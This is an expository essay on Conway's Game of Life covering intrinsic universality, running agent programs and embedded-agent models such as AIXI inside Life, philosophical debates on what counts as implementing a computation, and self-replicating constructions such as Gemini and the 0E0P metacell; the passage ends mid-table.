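Nesting also fills the simulated world's empty space with metapixels. A dead cell is a metapixel that is off, but it still has to run its clock and count its neighbours, so a complete simulated plane needs an infinite tiling even if only five of its cells are live. The one exception LifeWiki describes is the 0E0P metacell, which takes itself apart when it turns off and whose neighbours rebuild it when it has to turn on.

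### Simulating every automaton

Every cellular automaton trivially simulates itself, with each cell standing for itself, so Life's ability to do so is unremarkable. LifeWiki excludes this trivial case by requiring a unit cell to be larger than one cell. Life is distinctive because it can also simulate every other cellular automaton.

Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025), in *Self-replication and Computational Universality*, distinguish two meanings of "universal". An automaton is locally universal if it can host a universal computer in a bounded region that grows with the memory used, as Rendell's growing machine shows that Life can. It is globally universal, or intrinsically universal, if it can simulate every automaton of the same or lower dimension, using a block of its own cells for each simulated cell. They prove that every globally universal automaton is locally universal and that the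 reverse is false. Some reversible automata, whose rules can also be run backwards, can host a universal Turing machine but cannot globally simulate an automaton that loses information.

Durand and Róka (1998), in *The Game of Life*, proved that Life is globally universal. In their definition, Life simulates an automaton A if there is an encoder *f* and a fixed number of generations *T* such that

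$$f(A(c)) = L^{T}(f(c))$$

for every configuration *c* of A, where *L* stands for one generation of Life. Someone who takes a step in A and then encodes the result gets the same grid as someone who encodes first and then runs Life for *T* generations. *T* may depend on A but not on *c*, and the encoder has to treat every part of the grid in the same way.

The construction starts from the fact that the rule of any cellular automaton is a finite table. If binary numbers represent the states, the table becomes a logic circuit that a builder can make from glider gates. Large squares cover the plane, each containing one copy of the circuit, and glider paths connect each square to its neighbours. All the signals have to reach a circuit at the same time, so the shorter paths need detours. If the detours don't fit, the builder enlarges the whole layout by a factor *M*. The delays needed grow in proportion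 to *M*, but the delay that fits into the available space grows with *M*², so a large enough square always has room.

This also gives a shorter route to Turing machines. Some cellular automata can run a universal Turing machine with one cell for each square of the tape. Life can simulate those automata, so it can run the machine without a sliding-block memory. But the tape is then an endless row of circuits that must be in place before the run starts. Durand and Róka's definition of Turing universality allows this, though Rendell's growing machine does not need it.

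The two kinds of simulation also differ in speed. A Turing machine in Life could simulate a patch of Life by storing the cells on its tape and updating them one by one, but each simulated generation would take longer as the patch grew. Metapixels all update at once, so a simulated generation takes 35,328 real generations whatever the patch's size. Metapixels also preserve distance, because neighbours in the simulated world are neighbours on the real grid.

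### The limit on real-time simulation

In *Inducing an order on cellular automata by a grouping operation*, Mazoyer and Rapaport (1997) proved that no one-dimensional automaton is globally universal in real time, meaning that none can simulate all the others if a block *n* cells wide has to update every *n* generations. At that rate, the simulated speed of light equals the real one.

Their proof uses a rule for a row of cells. If a cell's left and right neighbours are in the same state, the cell copies them, and otherwise it stays as it is. Suppose an automaton with only two states simulates a version of this rule with three. Each simulated state is encoded as a block of *n* cells. Let *j* be the first position at which the three codes are not all the same. Two of the codes must match there, because a cell has only two possible values. Call the states with these codes X and Z, and the remaining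 state Y.

A block in state Y with an X on its left must become X if the block on its right is also X, but must stay Y if the block on its right is Z. The two outcomes require different values in the middle block's cell at position *j*. But in *n* generations, information from only the first *j* cells of the right-hand block can reach that cell, and X and Z have the same values in all of them. The cell would have to end up in two different states on the same information, so the simulation fails. An automaton with more states fails in the same way on a version of the rule that has one more state than the automaton. Mazoyer and Rapaport extended the argument to simulations that also group the cells of the simulated automaton into blocks.

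Durand and Róka's result is consistent with this, because they let *T* be as large as necessary. The OTCA metapixel takes 17.25 times as long as real time would allow. *Bulking I*, by Delorme, Mazoyer and colleagues, later generalised the grouping method to take universality into account. In the version that Cotler and colleagues describe, the delay no longer has to equal the width of the block.

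The theorem leaves open whether a pattern in Life can predict its own world in time. It covers only one-dimensional automata, and it rules out a single simulator that can run all of them in real time, while a predictor in Life has to deal with only one automaton. A predictor also does not need to reproduce every cell. To predict how a blinker will look after a million generations, it only has to check that a million is even. A universal computer in Life can run HashLife, so a pattern could use similar shortcuts wherever its surroundings repeat.

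Where there are no shortcuts, the speed of light also limits prediction. A cell's state in generation *t* may depend on starting states up to *t* cells away in every direction. Wherever the predictor is, some of those cells are at least *t* cells from it, and no information from them can reach it before generation *t*. A pattern can therefore finish its prediction before the event only if its designer wrote some of the starting states into it in advance, or if its surroundings are regular enough for it to infer them.

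### A sealed world

Durand and Róka's equation applies only to grids that the encoder could have produced. Cotler and colleagues likewise define the decoder as a partial map, undefined on grids that are not valid encodings. For metapixels, a valid grid is a complete tiling of intact, synchronized copies. As long as the grid stays like this, the metapixels turn on and off exactly as cells do in Life.

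A pattern made of metapixels therefore encounters only simulated events, such as simulated gliders and simulated ash. No experiment it ran could reveal the metapixels' clock or its period of 35,328 generations, because the sequence of on and off states would be the same on a real grid. Nesting doesn't protect the pattern either, because the simulated world follows the same rule as the real one, so a simulated glider can still damage a simulated machine.

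If a stray real glider runs into an eater that absorbs it, nothing changes in the simulated world. If it removes the leading ship of a line that is counting neighbours, the count comes out one too high, and a live metapixel with three live neighbours turns off. It might also remove the boat that marks a metapixel as off. The neighbours would then count that metapixel as on while its display stayed dark, because separate ships control the display. A hit on the clock could stop the metapixel, and the debris could spread to others. How often a tiling could survive such hits depends on its uncontrolled surroundings in the real grid.

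An agent inside the simulated world might notice that a cell with three live neighbours had died. The rule of Life had correctly described everything the agent had seen before, but it could not explain this death. The state of the simulated world includes only whether each metapixel is on or off, so the glider that caused the death has no position or direction there, and the agent could not have seen it approaching.

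## Can every computable agent program run in Life?

Every computable agent program can run in Life, if running a program means that the cells of some pattern go through its steps. The proof assumes that a universal computer can be built in Life and adds that a program can simulate an agent's surroundings as well as the agent.

### The argument

1. An agent program is a computable function π. It takes the history of observations and actions so far and returns the next action.
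2. A computable environment is a computable function μ. It takes the history, including the latest action, and returns the next observation.
3. One Turing machine can compute both functions in turn. It works out an action from the history on its tape, adds the action to the tape, works out the next observation, adds that too, and starts again.
4. For every Turing machine and every starting tape, some finite pattern in Life goes through the machine's steps, provided that the rest of the grid is empty.
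5. So for every computable agent program and every computable environment, some finite pattern in Life carries out their whole interaction.

In symbols, the loop in step 3 alternates between

$$a_t = \pi(o_1 a_1 \ldots a_{t-1} o_t) \quad \text{and} \quad o_{t+1} = \mu(o_1 a_1 \ldots o_t a_t)$$

Step 1 uses a standard definition. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, also treat a deterministic policy as a function from histories to actions. The policy and the environment must each return an answer for every history that comes up, or the loop gets stuck. If the environment involves chance, the encoder can write enough coin-toss results on the tape beforehand for any fixed number of rounds.

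A thermostat makes a small example. The program observes the temperature as a whole number. It turns the heater on at 18 degrees or below and off at 21 or above, and in between it leaves the heater as it was. The simulated room warms by two degrees in each round with the heater on and cools by one degree in each round with it off. If the room starts at 19 degrees with the heater off, the loop runs like this:

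| Round | Observation | Action | Next temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | off | 18 |
| 2 | 18 | on | 20 |
| 3 | 20 | on | 22 |
| 4 | 22 | off | 21 |
| 5 | 21 | off | 20 |
| 6 | 20 | off | 19 |

Round 7 is the same as round 1, so the cycle repeats forever. At 20 degrees the heater is on in round 3 and off in round 6, because the action depends on the history as well as the latest observation.

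The tape needs only five squares to hold the temperature in binary and one for the heater. The head reads the temperature, changes the heater square if necessary, and goes back to raise or lower the temperature. Some lines of the machine's table belong to the thermostat and others to the room, but the same head carries out all of them.

### Dennett's chess player

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, imagined a more ambitious program, a Life pattern that plays chess against itself. This is possible because a universal machine can imitate any chess computer. The chessboard, like the simulated room, would exist only as symbols inside the machine.

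Dennett considered three ways an observer could predict such a pattern. Applying the rule of Life to every cell never fails but takes an enormous amount of work. An observer who knows how the machine is built can instead follow its symbols and states. An observer who knows that it plays chess can look for White's best move and expect the machine to make it. Dennett calls this last method the intentional stance, and he estimated that it replaces a calculation over a few trillion cells and a few hundred thousand generations. The real calculation would be longer, since Rendell's universal machine of 2010 completes only about 16 machine cycles in 300,000 generations.

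Dennett used the example to defend what he called mild realism about beliefs and goals. On his account, a pattern in data is real if it allows a description shorter than a list of every item. A picture of black bars with a few stray dots contains a real pattern, because someone can describe the bars and then list the exceptions. Describing the Life machine as a chess player that wants to win is efficient in the same way, so its goals are real patterns even if no part of the machine is labelled "goal". Jerry Fodor defended a stronger realism that required beliefs to match structures in the brain, while Richard Rorty held that the pattern exists only in the observer's interpretation.

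This gives a test for calling a pattern an agent, which the universality theorem does not. The test is easy to pass. According to the London Review of Books' *Dennett’s Ark*, Dennett sometimes applies the intentional stance even to a thermostat. The simulated thermostat would pass, although a six-row table already predicts everything it does, so describing it as having goals does little to make prediction easier.

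Predictions from the intentional stance can also fail. The chess program may play badly, and Dennett adds that debris may drift in and break the machine before the game ends. An observer could predict the breakage by applying the rule to every cell, including the debris, but not by thinking only about chess.

### AIXI and the cost of time

The argument does not cover Hutter's ideal agent AIXI, which is not computable. Some of the programs in its formula run forever without producing their next output, and identifying all of them would require solving Turing's halting problem, which no algorithm can do. According to Wyeth and Hutter, computing AIXI exactly may be as hard as problems in a class called Δ⁰₃. If so, even a device that could tell whether any given program halts would not be enough to compute it. Orseau and Ring (2012) note in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* that an agent built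 to this definition would compute forever and never act.

Limits on time and memory remove the problem. Orseau and Ring build on Stuart Russell's bounded optimality, which judges an agent by how well it does on a particular computer. They limit each program to a fixed number of steps between observations and a fixed number of bits for its code and memory. A program that does not finish in time produces a default action. Every program within these limits, including the best one, is computable, although the equation that defines the best one is not. Some pattern in Life therefore runs the best program, even if nobody can work out which one.

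Wyeth and Hutter favour another variant, reflective AIXI, which can consider environments that contain agents like itself. A program can approximate it by improving its answer for as long as it runs, though it may never be able to declare the answer final. Life could also run this program.

The argument that these programs can run in Life doesn't cover how fast they run. As with metapixels, a slowdown matters only to a program that has to react to the real grid. If the thermostat ran on Rendell's machine with a growing tape and needed 100 machine cycles per round, each round would last 2.3 million generations. But the simulated room would not cool until the thermostat had acted.

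### What counts as running a program?

Step 4 is the claim that a pattern goes through a machine's steps. If any way of matching the pattern's states to the machine's is enough for this, then almost any object can run almost any program.

Hilary Putnam argued for this conclusion in 1988. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) explains Putnam's reasoning with the example of a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. Suppose an automaton alternates between states A and B, going through ABABABA in that time. The rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, so each of the seven minutes has its own set of physical states. Let *a* mean that the rock is in one of the states from minutes 1, 3, 5 or 7, and *b* that it is in one from minutes 2, 4 or 6. The rock then goes through *abababa*, which matches the automaton step for step. The same method works for any finite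 automaton without inputs. Shagrir recounts John Searle's similar claim that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar.

According to *Does Every Physical System Compute?*, almost everyone who writes about the philosophy of computation rejects this conclusion, because it would make the claim that something computes trivial. Finding the mistake is harder. Chalmers answers that an implementation must also be able to make the right transitions in circumstances that didn't occur. Whenever the rock is in state *a*, however it got there, it must go on to state *b*, but a slightly different environment could have pushed it into some other state. The automaton's unused states also need physical counterparts that would behave correctly if they came up.

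Chalmers then showed that a very simple object can meet both demands. It needs a clock, which passes reliably through a series of different states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. On an otherwise empty Life grid, a glider can be the clock and a block out of its path can be the dial. An observer matches generation 0 to round 1 of the thermostat loop, generation 1 to round 2, and so on. Other positions of the block stand for runs that begin with other temperatures. By Chalmers's proof, the glider and the block implement the whole loop.

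This works because the loop has no input from outside. The thermostat takes the temperature as input, but the room supplies it, so the thermostat and room together form an automaton without inputs. Chalmers concluded that such automata are too simple to describe a mind.

Adding inputs does not entirely solve the problem. For example, a program could test whether each input is prime and then output 0 either way. A device that always outputs 0 would count as running this program if it also had a dial and kept a record of its inputs.

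Chalmers therefore turned to automata whose states have many parts, such as the squares of a tape or the cells of a cellular automaton. Each part must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and the system must respond correctly to every combination of their values. A Turing machine in Life can pass this test. If someone rearranged its gliders to change the stored temperature to 25, the machine would turn the heater off. The glider and the block fail because neither has a region that stores the temperature separately from the heater's setting.

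Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, replied to Chalmers with a weaker version of Putnam's result, that over a finite period every open system implements an automaton's trace, meaning the sequence of states the automaton goes through in one run. But a trace does not make something an agent program as step 1 defines it, because π assigns an action to every history, including histories that never occur. For example, the trace of the thermostat loop in the table does not determine what the thermostat would do at 25 degrees. Chalmers compares such a case to a videotape of his life, which could go through the same sequence of states without being a cognitive system.

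Cotler and colleagues guard against trivial computers in another way, by limiting how much work the observer can do. Let *T* be one step of the Turing machine and *f* one step of the physical system. With *E* as the encoder and *D* as the decoder, the system simulates the machine only if

$$D \circ f^{\,n} \circ E = T^{\,n} \quad \text{for every } n \geq 0$$

In words, encoding a tape, letting the system take *n* steps, and decoding the result must give the same tape as *n* steps of the machine. For Rendell's machine, *f* is one full machine cycle. The condition covers every *n*, so it applies to loops that never halt.

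The encoder and decoder must also be simpler than the computation that the observer attributes to the system. Cotler and colleagues give two examples of what goes wrong otherwise:

- **A counter with a powerful decoder.** A row of cells keeps the starting tape unchanged and adds a 1 to the end of a list in every generation. The decoder counts the 1s, runs the Turing machine for that many steps itself, and reports the result.
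- **A moving row with a powerful encoder.** The encoder works out the tape after every step in advance and writes all the results along an endless row. The automaton only shifts the row to the left, so that each result arrives in turn.

Both satisfy the equation. Cotler and colleagues exclude them by limiting how long the encoder and decoder can run, based on the length of the tape. A Turing machine can run for any number of steps and then leave a single symbol, so a decoder with a time limit based on that one-symbol tape cannot always repeat the whole run. The encoder must also finish, so it cannot produce an endless list of results.

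Rendell's machine does its own computing, because its encoder only places gliders that represent the symbols and its decoder only reads them back. For the thermostat matched to a glider, the decoder does all the computing in the loop, though this is only dividing the number of generations by six and looking up the remainder in a table.

### The simulated room and the real grid

Cotler and colleagues' condition must hold for every starting tape, but not for every possible grid around the machine. The encoder fills a finite region and sets a background for everything outside it, usually empty space. The designer in step 4 likewise decides the state of every cell.

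The thermostat therefore does not observe the grid on which its circuits lie. The number 18 is an entry on the tape, and a block 50 cells away from the machine does not change it. Turning on the heater does not change anything outside the machine. The program is like Demski and Garrabrant's Alexei, with one part of the tape as its screen and another as its controller. The machine that runs the program is like Emmy, because its surroundings can damage it.

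Something outside could still change the temperature by accident. In binary, 22 is 10110. If a stray glider destroyed the glider that stores the middle digit and left no debris, the number on the tape would become 10010, which is 18, and the thermostat would turn the heater on. This would be the correct response, since the temperature of the simulated room is whatever number is on the tape. But the thermostat could not detect that the change came from outside.

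An agent's beliefs about its world can likewise leave out the machine that runs it. In *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, Bensinger (2013) imagined an agent named Cai that believes it is the middle tile of a three-by-three cellular automaton. Each tile is white, black or grey. Cai receives four colours at a time, such as cyan, yellow, yellow, magenta, and assumes they show its neighbours to the south, west, north and east.

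Cai can explain these data in at least two ways. In one, each colour always stands for the same shade, and the laws that change the tiles need several exceptions. In another, a grey tile to the north looks the same as a black one, and a single law is enough: neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades. Both fit everything Cai has seen so far but predict different futures. Bensinger calls the part of each explanation that connects colours to tiles a bridge hypothesis. Even an agent that correctly assumed it lived in a cellular automaton would have to work out how its observations depended on the cells.

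Cai is also wrong about itself, because a single tile cannot do all of its reasoning. Bensinger concludes that either Cai's computations happen outside the grid it describes, or the grid is much more complicated than Cai thinks. A designer could make the first possibility true in Life by writing Cai's small grid on the tape in place of the thermostat's room. Cai might then discover the exact laws of the small grid without learning anything about the circuits that compute it. It could perhaps learn one fact about its machine by counting the tape squares it was using, but the count would not tell it where they were or what was coming towards them.

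Soares's *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* describes the more general task of using sensory data to infer a universe that contains and computes the agent. One approach is to change AIXI's assumption that its actions come from outside the world. Wyeth and Hutter study a version called joint AIXI, which expects the same rules to produce both its actions and its observations, as they would in Life.

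However, Wyeth and Hutter prove that joint AIXI's method of prediction can fail in a very simple environment, one that returns each action, 0 or 1, as the reward. For some infinite sequences of actions, the probability the method gives to the whole sequence of rewards falls towards zero. No program can generate such a sequence, so it cannot come from a computable agent in a computable room. They also show that rescaling the probabilities to add up to one lets the method learn any deterministic environment, whatever the actions. But joint AIXI still receives a reward after every action, and nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy.

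Orseau and Ring removed these protections. They first allowed the environment to rewrite an agent's code and memory, while an outside device still did the agent's computing. In this setting, no agent can be as good as every other in all environments. For any agent, there is an environment that reads its code and always gives it a reward of 0, while giving every other agent a reward of 1. Orseau and Ring then removed the outside device, so that the environment computes the agent too. The value of an agent becomes

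$$V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\bigl[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\bigr]$$

Here π<sub>*t*</sub> is the state of the agent's part of the world at time *t*, and ρ gives the probability of each possible state given the earlier ones. The function *u* measures how good the history so far is, and γ<sub>*t*</sub> is the weight on time *t*. The formula has no separate symbols for actions and observations. The designer chooses only the starting state π<sub>1</sub>, which must fit within a fixed number of bits, and the best agent is the starting state with the highest value.

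Wyeth and Hutter accept that this model seems to capture all the problems of being embedded, but they doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little.

Orseau and Ring apply the model to Life. The designer fills a square of cells, and the cells around it may be in any state. One part of the square is the agent's "heart", and the agent scores 1 for each generation in which the heart keeps its pattern and 0 once it is gone. Gliders from outside can destroy the heart, so the agent has to avoid them. Orseau and Ring suggest that an agent in a large enough square might need to learn about its surroundings and react intelligently to them.

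This definition states the problem of surviving in uncontrolled surroundings exactly, but it does not show that any pattern can solve it. It picks out the best square of a given size, however badly that square does. If no square could keep its heart for more than ten generations, one that kept it for ten would still count as optimal.

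## Does universality let a pattern build, move and copy itself?

An agent that could build things might repair itself, move out of danger or make copies of itself. Most of the computers described so far can do none of this, because they output only symbols. Rendell's growing machine builds only more tape. Universality alone does not guarantee these abilities, since at least one automaton can compute everything computable although nothing in it can copy itself. Life does have machines that move and copy themselves, but people had to work out how to construct them.

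### One description, used twice

In the 1940s von Neumann designed a universal constructor, a pattern that can build any pattern in a wide class from a description of it. The constructor has a tape that holds the description, a computer that reads the tape, and an arm that reaches into empty space and puts cells into the states the tape specifies. His automaton had 29 states per cell, and Cotler and colleagues cite estimates of 50,000 to 200,000 cells for the constructor.

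If the tape describes the constructor itself, the arm builds a second constructor, which needs a tape too. A description of the whole machine would have to include the tape, and so a description of the description, and so on without end. Von Neumann avoided this by leaving the tape out of the description and using it twice. The machine first interprets the symbols as instructions for building a new machine with a blank tape. It then copies the symbols onto the blank tape without interpreting them. Copying the symbols doesn't require a description of them, so there is no regress. Living cells also use DNA in both ways, reading it to make proteins and copying it when they divide. Von Neumann drew the distinction before anyone knew DNA's structure.

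Christopher Langton's loop, from 1984, does the same with only 86 cells in an automaton with eight states. Instructions circulate inside the loop. *Fully self-directed replication* (Goucher, 2018) explains that the loop carries them out four times, once for each side of the new loop, and then copies them into it. Langton's loop is not a universal computer, so a pattern can copy itself without being one.

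### Why a program that prints itself is not enough

It is tempting to think that a universal computer must make self-copying possible, because it can run a program that prints its own code. Programmers call such a program a quine. Here is one in Python:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores text with a gap marked `%r`. The second line prints that text with a quoted copy of itself in the gap, so the output is the two lines above. The quine follows von Neumann's method by using the stored text twice, once as a template and once as material to copy.

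However, a program that copies itself does not copy the computer running it. On Rendell's machine, a quine would leave a second copy of itself on the tape, but there would still be only one table and one head to read both copies. Cotler and colleagues point out that a head copying part of its tape does not create another head. Creating one requires a mechanism that turns symbols into new machinery at a chosen place on the grid.

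### Self-copying between two kinds of universality

Cotler and colleagues proved in October 2025 that this gap can be impossible to close. They compared automata that have universal self-replicators with the two classes described earlier, locally universal automata, which can host a universal computer, and globally universal ones, which can simulate every automaton block by block. The result is a strict order:

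$$\text{globally universal} \subsetneq \text{universally self-replicating} \subsetneq \text{locally universal}$$

Every automaton in a class further left also belongs to the classes on its right, and each step leaves some automata out.

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of genuine self-replication. Under a two-state rule devised by Edward Fredkin, every pattern multiplies, even a photograph, because the rule itself does the copying. Cotler and colleagues therefore set minimum conditions. A pattern must pass through at least two different states, and the number of copies that pass through the same states must grow without limit. Everything outside a finite region must start as a simple repeating background, and the number of copies must be finite whenever they are counted. These last two conditions prevent a designer from placing infinitely many copies in advance.

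Their counterexample is the "non-talking heads" automaton, a single row of cells. Each cell holds a tape symbol, sometimes an arrow, and sometimes a head in one of the states of a universal Turing machine. A head reads, writes and moves as in an ordinary Turing machine, and it marks each cell it leaves with an arrow pointing in the direction it went. One head on a row with no arrows runs the universal machine, so the automaton is locally universal.

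Two extra rules keep heads from communicating. Heads that come to stand next to each other halt. A head also halts if it is about to enter a cell whose arrow points away from it. A head's own arrows always point towards it, because each shows which way it last left. For example, two heads (H) might have marked the row like this:

```
→ → H ← → H ←
```

The head on the left can move one cell to the right. A second move in that direction makes it halt, because the next arrow points to the other head.

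Each head therefore always stays between the cells where the heads on either side of it started. If a neighbouring head is still in its starting cell, the two meet and halt. If the neighbour has moved further away, it left an arrow that stops the approaching head.

The rule also never creates a head, and a cell changes only if a head is in it or next to it. A copy counts only if it changes, so a fixed number of heads can support only a limited number of copies. A head can fill its territory with copies of its own program, as a quine does, but those copies do not change. Starting with infinitely many heads does not help either, because any changing pattern that repeats along the row already occurs infinitely often at the start.

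Reversible automata show that the other step in the order is strict. They are never globally universal, but Tommaso Toffoli proved that for any automaton, some reversible automaton with one extra dimension can simulate it. A three-dimensional reversible automaton can therefore simulate von Neumann's two-dimensional one, including its replicator. Cotler and colleagues also built a one-dimensional version of the replicator. They made its arm place each copy beside the parent, inside a strip of fixed height, and encoded the strip in a single row of cells with more states. A two-dimensional reversible automaton can simulate this version.

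The non-talking heads fail the minimum condition, so they stay out of the middle class however people eventually define self-replication. The other half of the theorem, that every globally universal automaton has replicators, also needs the natural convention that an automaton counts as having a replicator if it can simulate one block by block.

Durand and Róka proved that Life is globally universal, which puts it in the most capable class. Rule 110, a one-dimensional automaton with two states, can host a universal computer, but no one knows whether it has a universal self-replicator. Cotler and colleagues conjecture that it does.

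The replicator that the theorem provides for Life, though, runs inside a simulation of an automaton such as von Neumann's. When it copies itself, it only changes the states of circuits that already cover the plane, whereas a machine that spreads across an empty Life grid has to build the circuits themselves.

### Building with gliders

Life machines build objects by colliding gliders, a method called glider synthesis. Ghassaei (2020) calls this a critical piece of Conway's proof that self-replicating machines exist in Life. Conway's blueprint appeared in *Winning Ways*, but nobody has built it. Greene (2013) writes in *New Technology from the Replicator Project* that the early proofs never appeared in detail, and that simulating one round of copying would take "a planet-sized computer and a geological epoch or two". Goucher's universal machine of 2009 could in principle have copied itself,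 but Greene judged that creating a new design would be less work than programming it.

A typical construction arm bends at a block called the elbow. Some groups of gliders push the elbow out or pull it back, as in Conway's sliding-block memory. Others collide with it to produce a glider that travels sideways to the building site, where it hits a target object and alters it. A long series of these hits turns the target into a circuit.

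The instructions for all this can be encoded in surprisingly few objects. In 2018 Goucher and Greene designed the reverse caber-tosser, a constructor that takes all its instructions from the positions of a fixed number of gliders. Esolang's *Game of Life* reports that 329 gliders were enough in 2018 and 15 by 2022. Since the gliders can start as far apart as necessary, the distances between them can encode instructions of any length.

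### Gemini and Greene's replicator

Andrew Wade's Gemini (2010) showed that circuits in Life can build copies of themselves. It starts with 846,278 live cells and has two identical halves, millions of cells apart, each with three construction arms. A tape of gliders travels back and forth between the halves.

Earlier constructors stored coded instructions and needed a lot of circuitry to turn them into gliders. Wade removed most of this circuitry. According to Greene, if an arm needs a glider in a certain lane at a certain time, the tape has a glider in the corresponding place. The machine is therefore smaller and has less to build.

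The passing tape makes each half of the pattern build a new half a little further on and delete the old one. LifeWiki's *Gemini* records that the whole pattern moves 5,120 cells vertically and 1,024 horizontally in 33,699,586 generations. It moves only about one cell vertically every 6,600 generations, but it was the first spaceship in Life to travel in a direction that was not horizontal, vertical or diagonal.

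Gemini interprets its tape but never copies it, so there is never more than one complete Gemini. Greene does not count it as a replicator, any more than a glider is one.

In November 2013 Greene published a pattern that does copy its tape. It had three versions, and the smallest shows both of von Neumann's steps clearly. In each cycle, the tape's gliders travel three times around a loop. According to LifeWiki's *Linear propagator*, they control the building of new circuitry on two trips, and the machine copies them on the other. The largest version has 290,096 live cells, nearly all of them in gliders. At the end of its cycle it returns to its starting state, and a second copy, 277 generations behind, lies 256 cells to the north.

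The child then blocks the parent from building again, so the line grows only at its newest end. Whether Greene's pattern is a true replicator depends on the definition. LifeWiki calls it arguably the first replicator in Life. Greene thought it met the technical definition because the parent could make another copy if somebody removed the child, but he didn't find the design very satisfactory.

### The 0E0P metacell, step by step

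Goucher's 0E0P metacell, which he worked on from 2014 to 2018, can have up to four children, and they can all have children of their own. It is a metapixel that builds its neighbours, and the automaton it simulates has cells with eight states, 0 to 7, and four neighbours. Goucher describes its life as follows:

1. The metacell receives a signal from 1 to 7 from each of its four neighbours. An empty space counts as 0.
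2. It combines the four signals, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, into the number 8³*a* + 8²*b* + 8*c* + *d*, which lies between 0 and 4,095.
3. It looks up this number in a table with 4,096 entries. The entry, from 0 to 7, is its new state.
4. If the new state is 0, it destroys itself without having any children.
5. Otherwise it builds a daughter in each vacant neighbouring space, sends its new state to all four neighbours, and then destroys itself.

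Each daughter has the same orientation as its parent and carries the same table, so the colony needs no central control. Goucher's video shows one metacell that builds four daughters and disappears. The daughters build nine more, briefly bringing the total to 13, and in the end only the middle one is left.

A few table entries are enough to produce this behaviour. Suppose that the original sends out the signal 1 and that *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* come from the north, east, south and west. The table could then contain these entries:

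| Metacell | Signals received | Number | New state |
|---|---|---|---|
| northern daughter of the original | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 8 | 2 |
| middle one of the nine | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1,170 | 1 |
| north-eastern one of the nine | 0, 0, 2, 2 | 18 | 0 |
| northernmost of the nine | 0, 0, 2, 0 | 16 | 0 |

The middle metacell survives because it is the only one that receives signals from all four sides. It is now in state 1, like the original, and the process can begin again. With a different rule table, the metacells would keep multiplying and fill the plane.

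The entry for four empty neighbours must be 0 so that empty space stays empty. The other 4,095 entries can each take eight values, which gives 8^4095 = 2^12,285 possible rules, the number in the forum thread *Sample metapatterns made of Calcyman's metacells*. Some of these rules simulate Life itself at half speed, and a simulated glider needs only a finite pattern.

Another thread, *Shrinking The 0E0P Metacell* (Anivec, 2024), gives the metacell's cycle as about 2^36 generations, or 69 billion, divided into 22 steps. A master clock signals the start of each job, and towards the end it triggers the removal of different parts one after another. To save space on the tape, the metacell stores the instructions for some repetitive parts as subroutines, and Goucher recalls that it reuses each of them 1,024 times.

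The table below compares the machines. The metacell's width is based on Goucher's prediction, made before he finished the metacell, that the width would be the square root of the period.

| Machine | Width in cells | Generations per cycle | Result of one cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, 2010 | 4.2 million | 34 million | the same machine in a new place |
| Greene's largest version, 2013 | 14.8 million | 237 million | one child |
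| Greene's smallest version, 2013 | 3.7 million | 89 million | one child |
| 0E0P metacell, 2018 | 262,144 | 69 billion | up to four children, and no parent |

In November 2021, Pavel Grankovskiy added another replicator that spreads in two dimensions. According to LifeWiki's *Quadratic replicator*, nobody has found a small or simple one in Life.

### What a universal constructor cannot build

A "universal" constructor in Life can build whatever gliders can build, but not every pattern. Some patterns, called Gardens of Eden, have no possible previous generation, so they can exist only if somebody puts them on the grid in generation 0. Edward Moore and John Myhill proved in the early 1960s that an automaton like Life has such patterns exactly when two different finite patterns can turn into the same one. This happens often in Life. For instance, a single live cell and an empty grid both lead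 to an empty grid. Because different patterns can share a result, a large enough patch has fewer possible results than possible patterns, so some patterns have no predecessor.

Gardens of Eden cannot survive or recur, so they would be of little use as parts of a machine. Conway asked whether patterns that last can also be impossible to build. In 1972 he asked for a configuration that could arise only from itself, and in 1992 for a still life that could be present only if it was there from the beginning.

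Some Game of Life patterns cannot be built by any constructor, however long its tape and however many gliders it uses. Esolang reports that in 2022 Ville Salo and Ilkka Törmä found a pattern of 22 by 28 cells that must already appear in any generation that leads directly to it. The same is true of that earlier generation, so the pattern must have been there since generation 0. In the same year, a builder named Cunningham found an oscillator of 60 by 53 cells that must appear in any of its ancestors. A designer can place either pattern on the grid, but a machine with one as a working part could never build a complete copy of itself or replace the part if it broke.

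### Do replicators arise by themselves?

Replicators are not likely to appear in an automaton just because it can support them. The clearest case is a reversible automaton in which every cell starts in a random state, independently of the others. Cotler and colleagues note that the cells are then just as random at every later generation. A given pattern therefore never becomes more common. Even if the automaton can host a replicator, any copies the replicator makes on a random grid are offset by losses elsewhere.

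Life is not reversible, so this argument does not apply to it. Most evidence about automatic emergence comes from simpler worlds. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments on "soups" of 131,072 random programs, each 64 bytes long. The main language, BFF, has ten instructions, some of which copy a byte. The experimenters repeatedly joined two programs end to end, ran them as one, and separated them again. Programs could overwrite themselves and their partners, and were not rewarded for anything they did. In 40 per cent of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over the soup within about 16,000 rounds.

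The outcome depended heavily on the language. In a version of Forth that has a one-byte replicator, almost every run produced a takeover within 1,000 rounds. No takeover occurred in SUBLEQ, a Turing-complete language whose only instruction subtracts one number from another and jumps if the result is not positive. The shortest replicator that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues managed to write in it takes 60 bytes. They made a variant with a 25-byte replicator, but the soup still stayed random after billions of executions. When they added one of their own replicators to either soup, its copies often took over quickly, so both versions could support replicators even though none had arisen unaided.

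Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that in most of their soups, replicators came mainly from programs modifying themselves and each other. But they looked for the moment when the soup became repetitive, so they could notice a replicator only after it had spread. *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), from the same team at Google, used a test that detects a single replicator. The test runs a program against random partners for five rounds and checks that the program's bytes keep reappearing.

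The new test changed the explanation. The table shows how many programs they had to examine, on average, before they found a replicator:

| Source of the programs | Programs examined |
|---|---|
| a BFF soup with interactions | 5 million |
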